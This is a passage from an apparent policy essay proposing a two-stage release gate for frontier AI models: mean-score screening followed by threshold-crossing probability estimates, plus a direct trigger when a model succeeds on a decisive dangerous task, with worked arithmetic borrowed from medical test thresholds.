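Forecasters' lack of a track record is harder to fix, but they could build a partial one by predicting results that arrive within months, as they did for the laboratory trial with novices.

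### A two-stage design

Mean scores and threshold-crossing probabilities are useful at different stages, so a release gate can use both. In the first stage, evaluators use mean scores to track trends and identify which models need a full assessment. In the second, they estimate crossing probabilities, publish their assumptions and compare the results with a limit set in advance. If the model completes a decisive task at any point, safeguards begin at once.

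The screen has to be cautious, because later tests can't correct its misses. If it clears 10 per cent of dangerous models, the whole gate will release at least that share, however good the second stage is. Developers should therefore set the score that triggers a full assessment well below the level that worries them, and should screen each dangerous domain separately. OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google's alert thresholds already work roughly like this.

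In the second stage, the cost rule can also show when another test is worth running. The medical version does this with two further limits. For an unstable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report a treatment limit of a 3.4 per cent probability of disease. A standard test is useful only if that probability is between 0.08 and 23 per cent. Below that range, treatment wouldn't be worthwhile even after a positive result, and above it, treatment would be worthwhile even after a negative one.

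The same calculation works for a deployment gate. Suppose the limit on the crossing probability is 1 per cent, and a proposed test detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The test can change the decision only if the crossing probability beforehand is between about 0.13 and 4.3 per cent. If that probability is 10 per cent, the model would still be over the limit after a clean result, so the developer would need a better test or stronger safeguards.

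The direct trigger covers evidence that an average would hide. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a 99.9 per cent benchmark score is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. In a dangerous-capability test, the equivalent of those failures is a rare success. A task is decisive if completing it amounts to most of what the threshold describes, such as producing a working attack on well-defended software rather than solving a practice exercise.

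Evaluators still have to check a success on a decisive task. Suppose the prior crossing probability was 1 per cent, a dangerous model would certainly succeed, and checking wrongly confirms a success for 1 per cent of safe models. A confirmed success then raises the crossing probability to about 50 per cent, far above a 1 per cent limit but well short of proof. With 50 decisive tasks and the same error rate for each, a safe model would have a 39 per cent chance of setting off the trigger by mistake. The list of decisive tasks should therefore be short, and evaluators should repeat each success from a fresh start with the safeguards in place.

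The trigger suits cyber operations and AI research better than biology, where a decisive task would require making something dangerous in a laboratory. A gate for biology would have to rely almost entirely on the estimated probability, which is only as good as the evidence linking written tests to real work.

Someone also has to set the cost ratio. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed most strongly with the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds (an average of −1.43), but they also leaned against leaving the task to governments alone (−0.42). A developer could publish its own ratio now so that a regulator or the public could at least dispute it before the next release.
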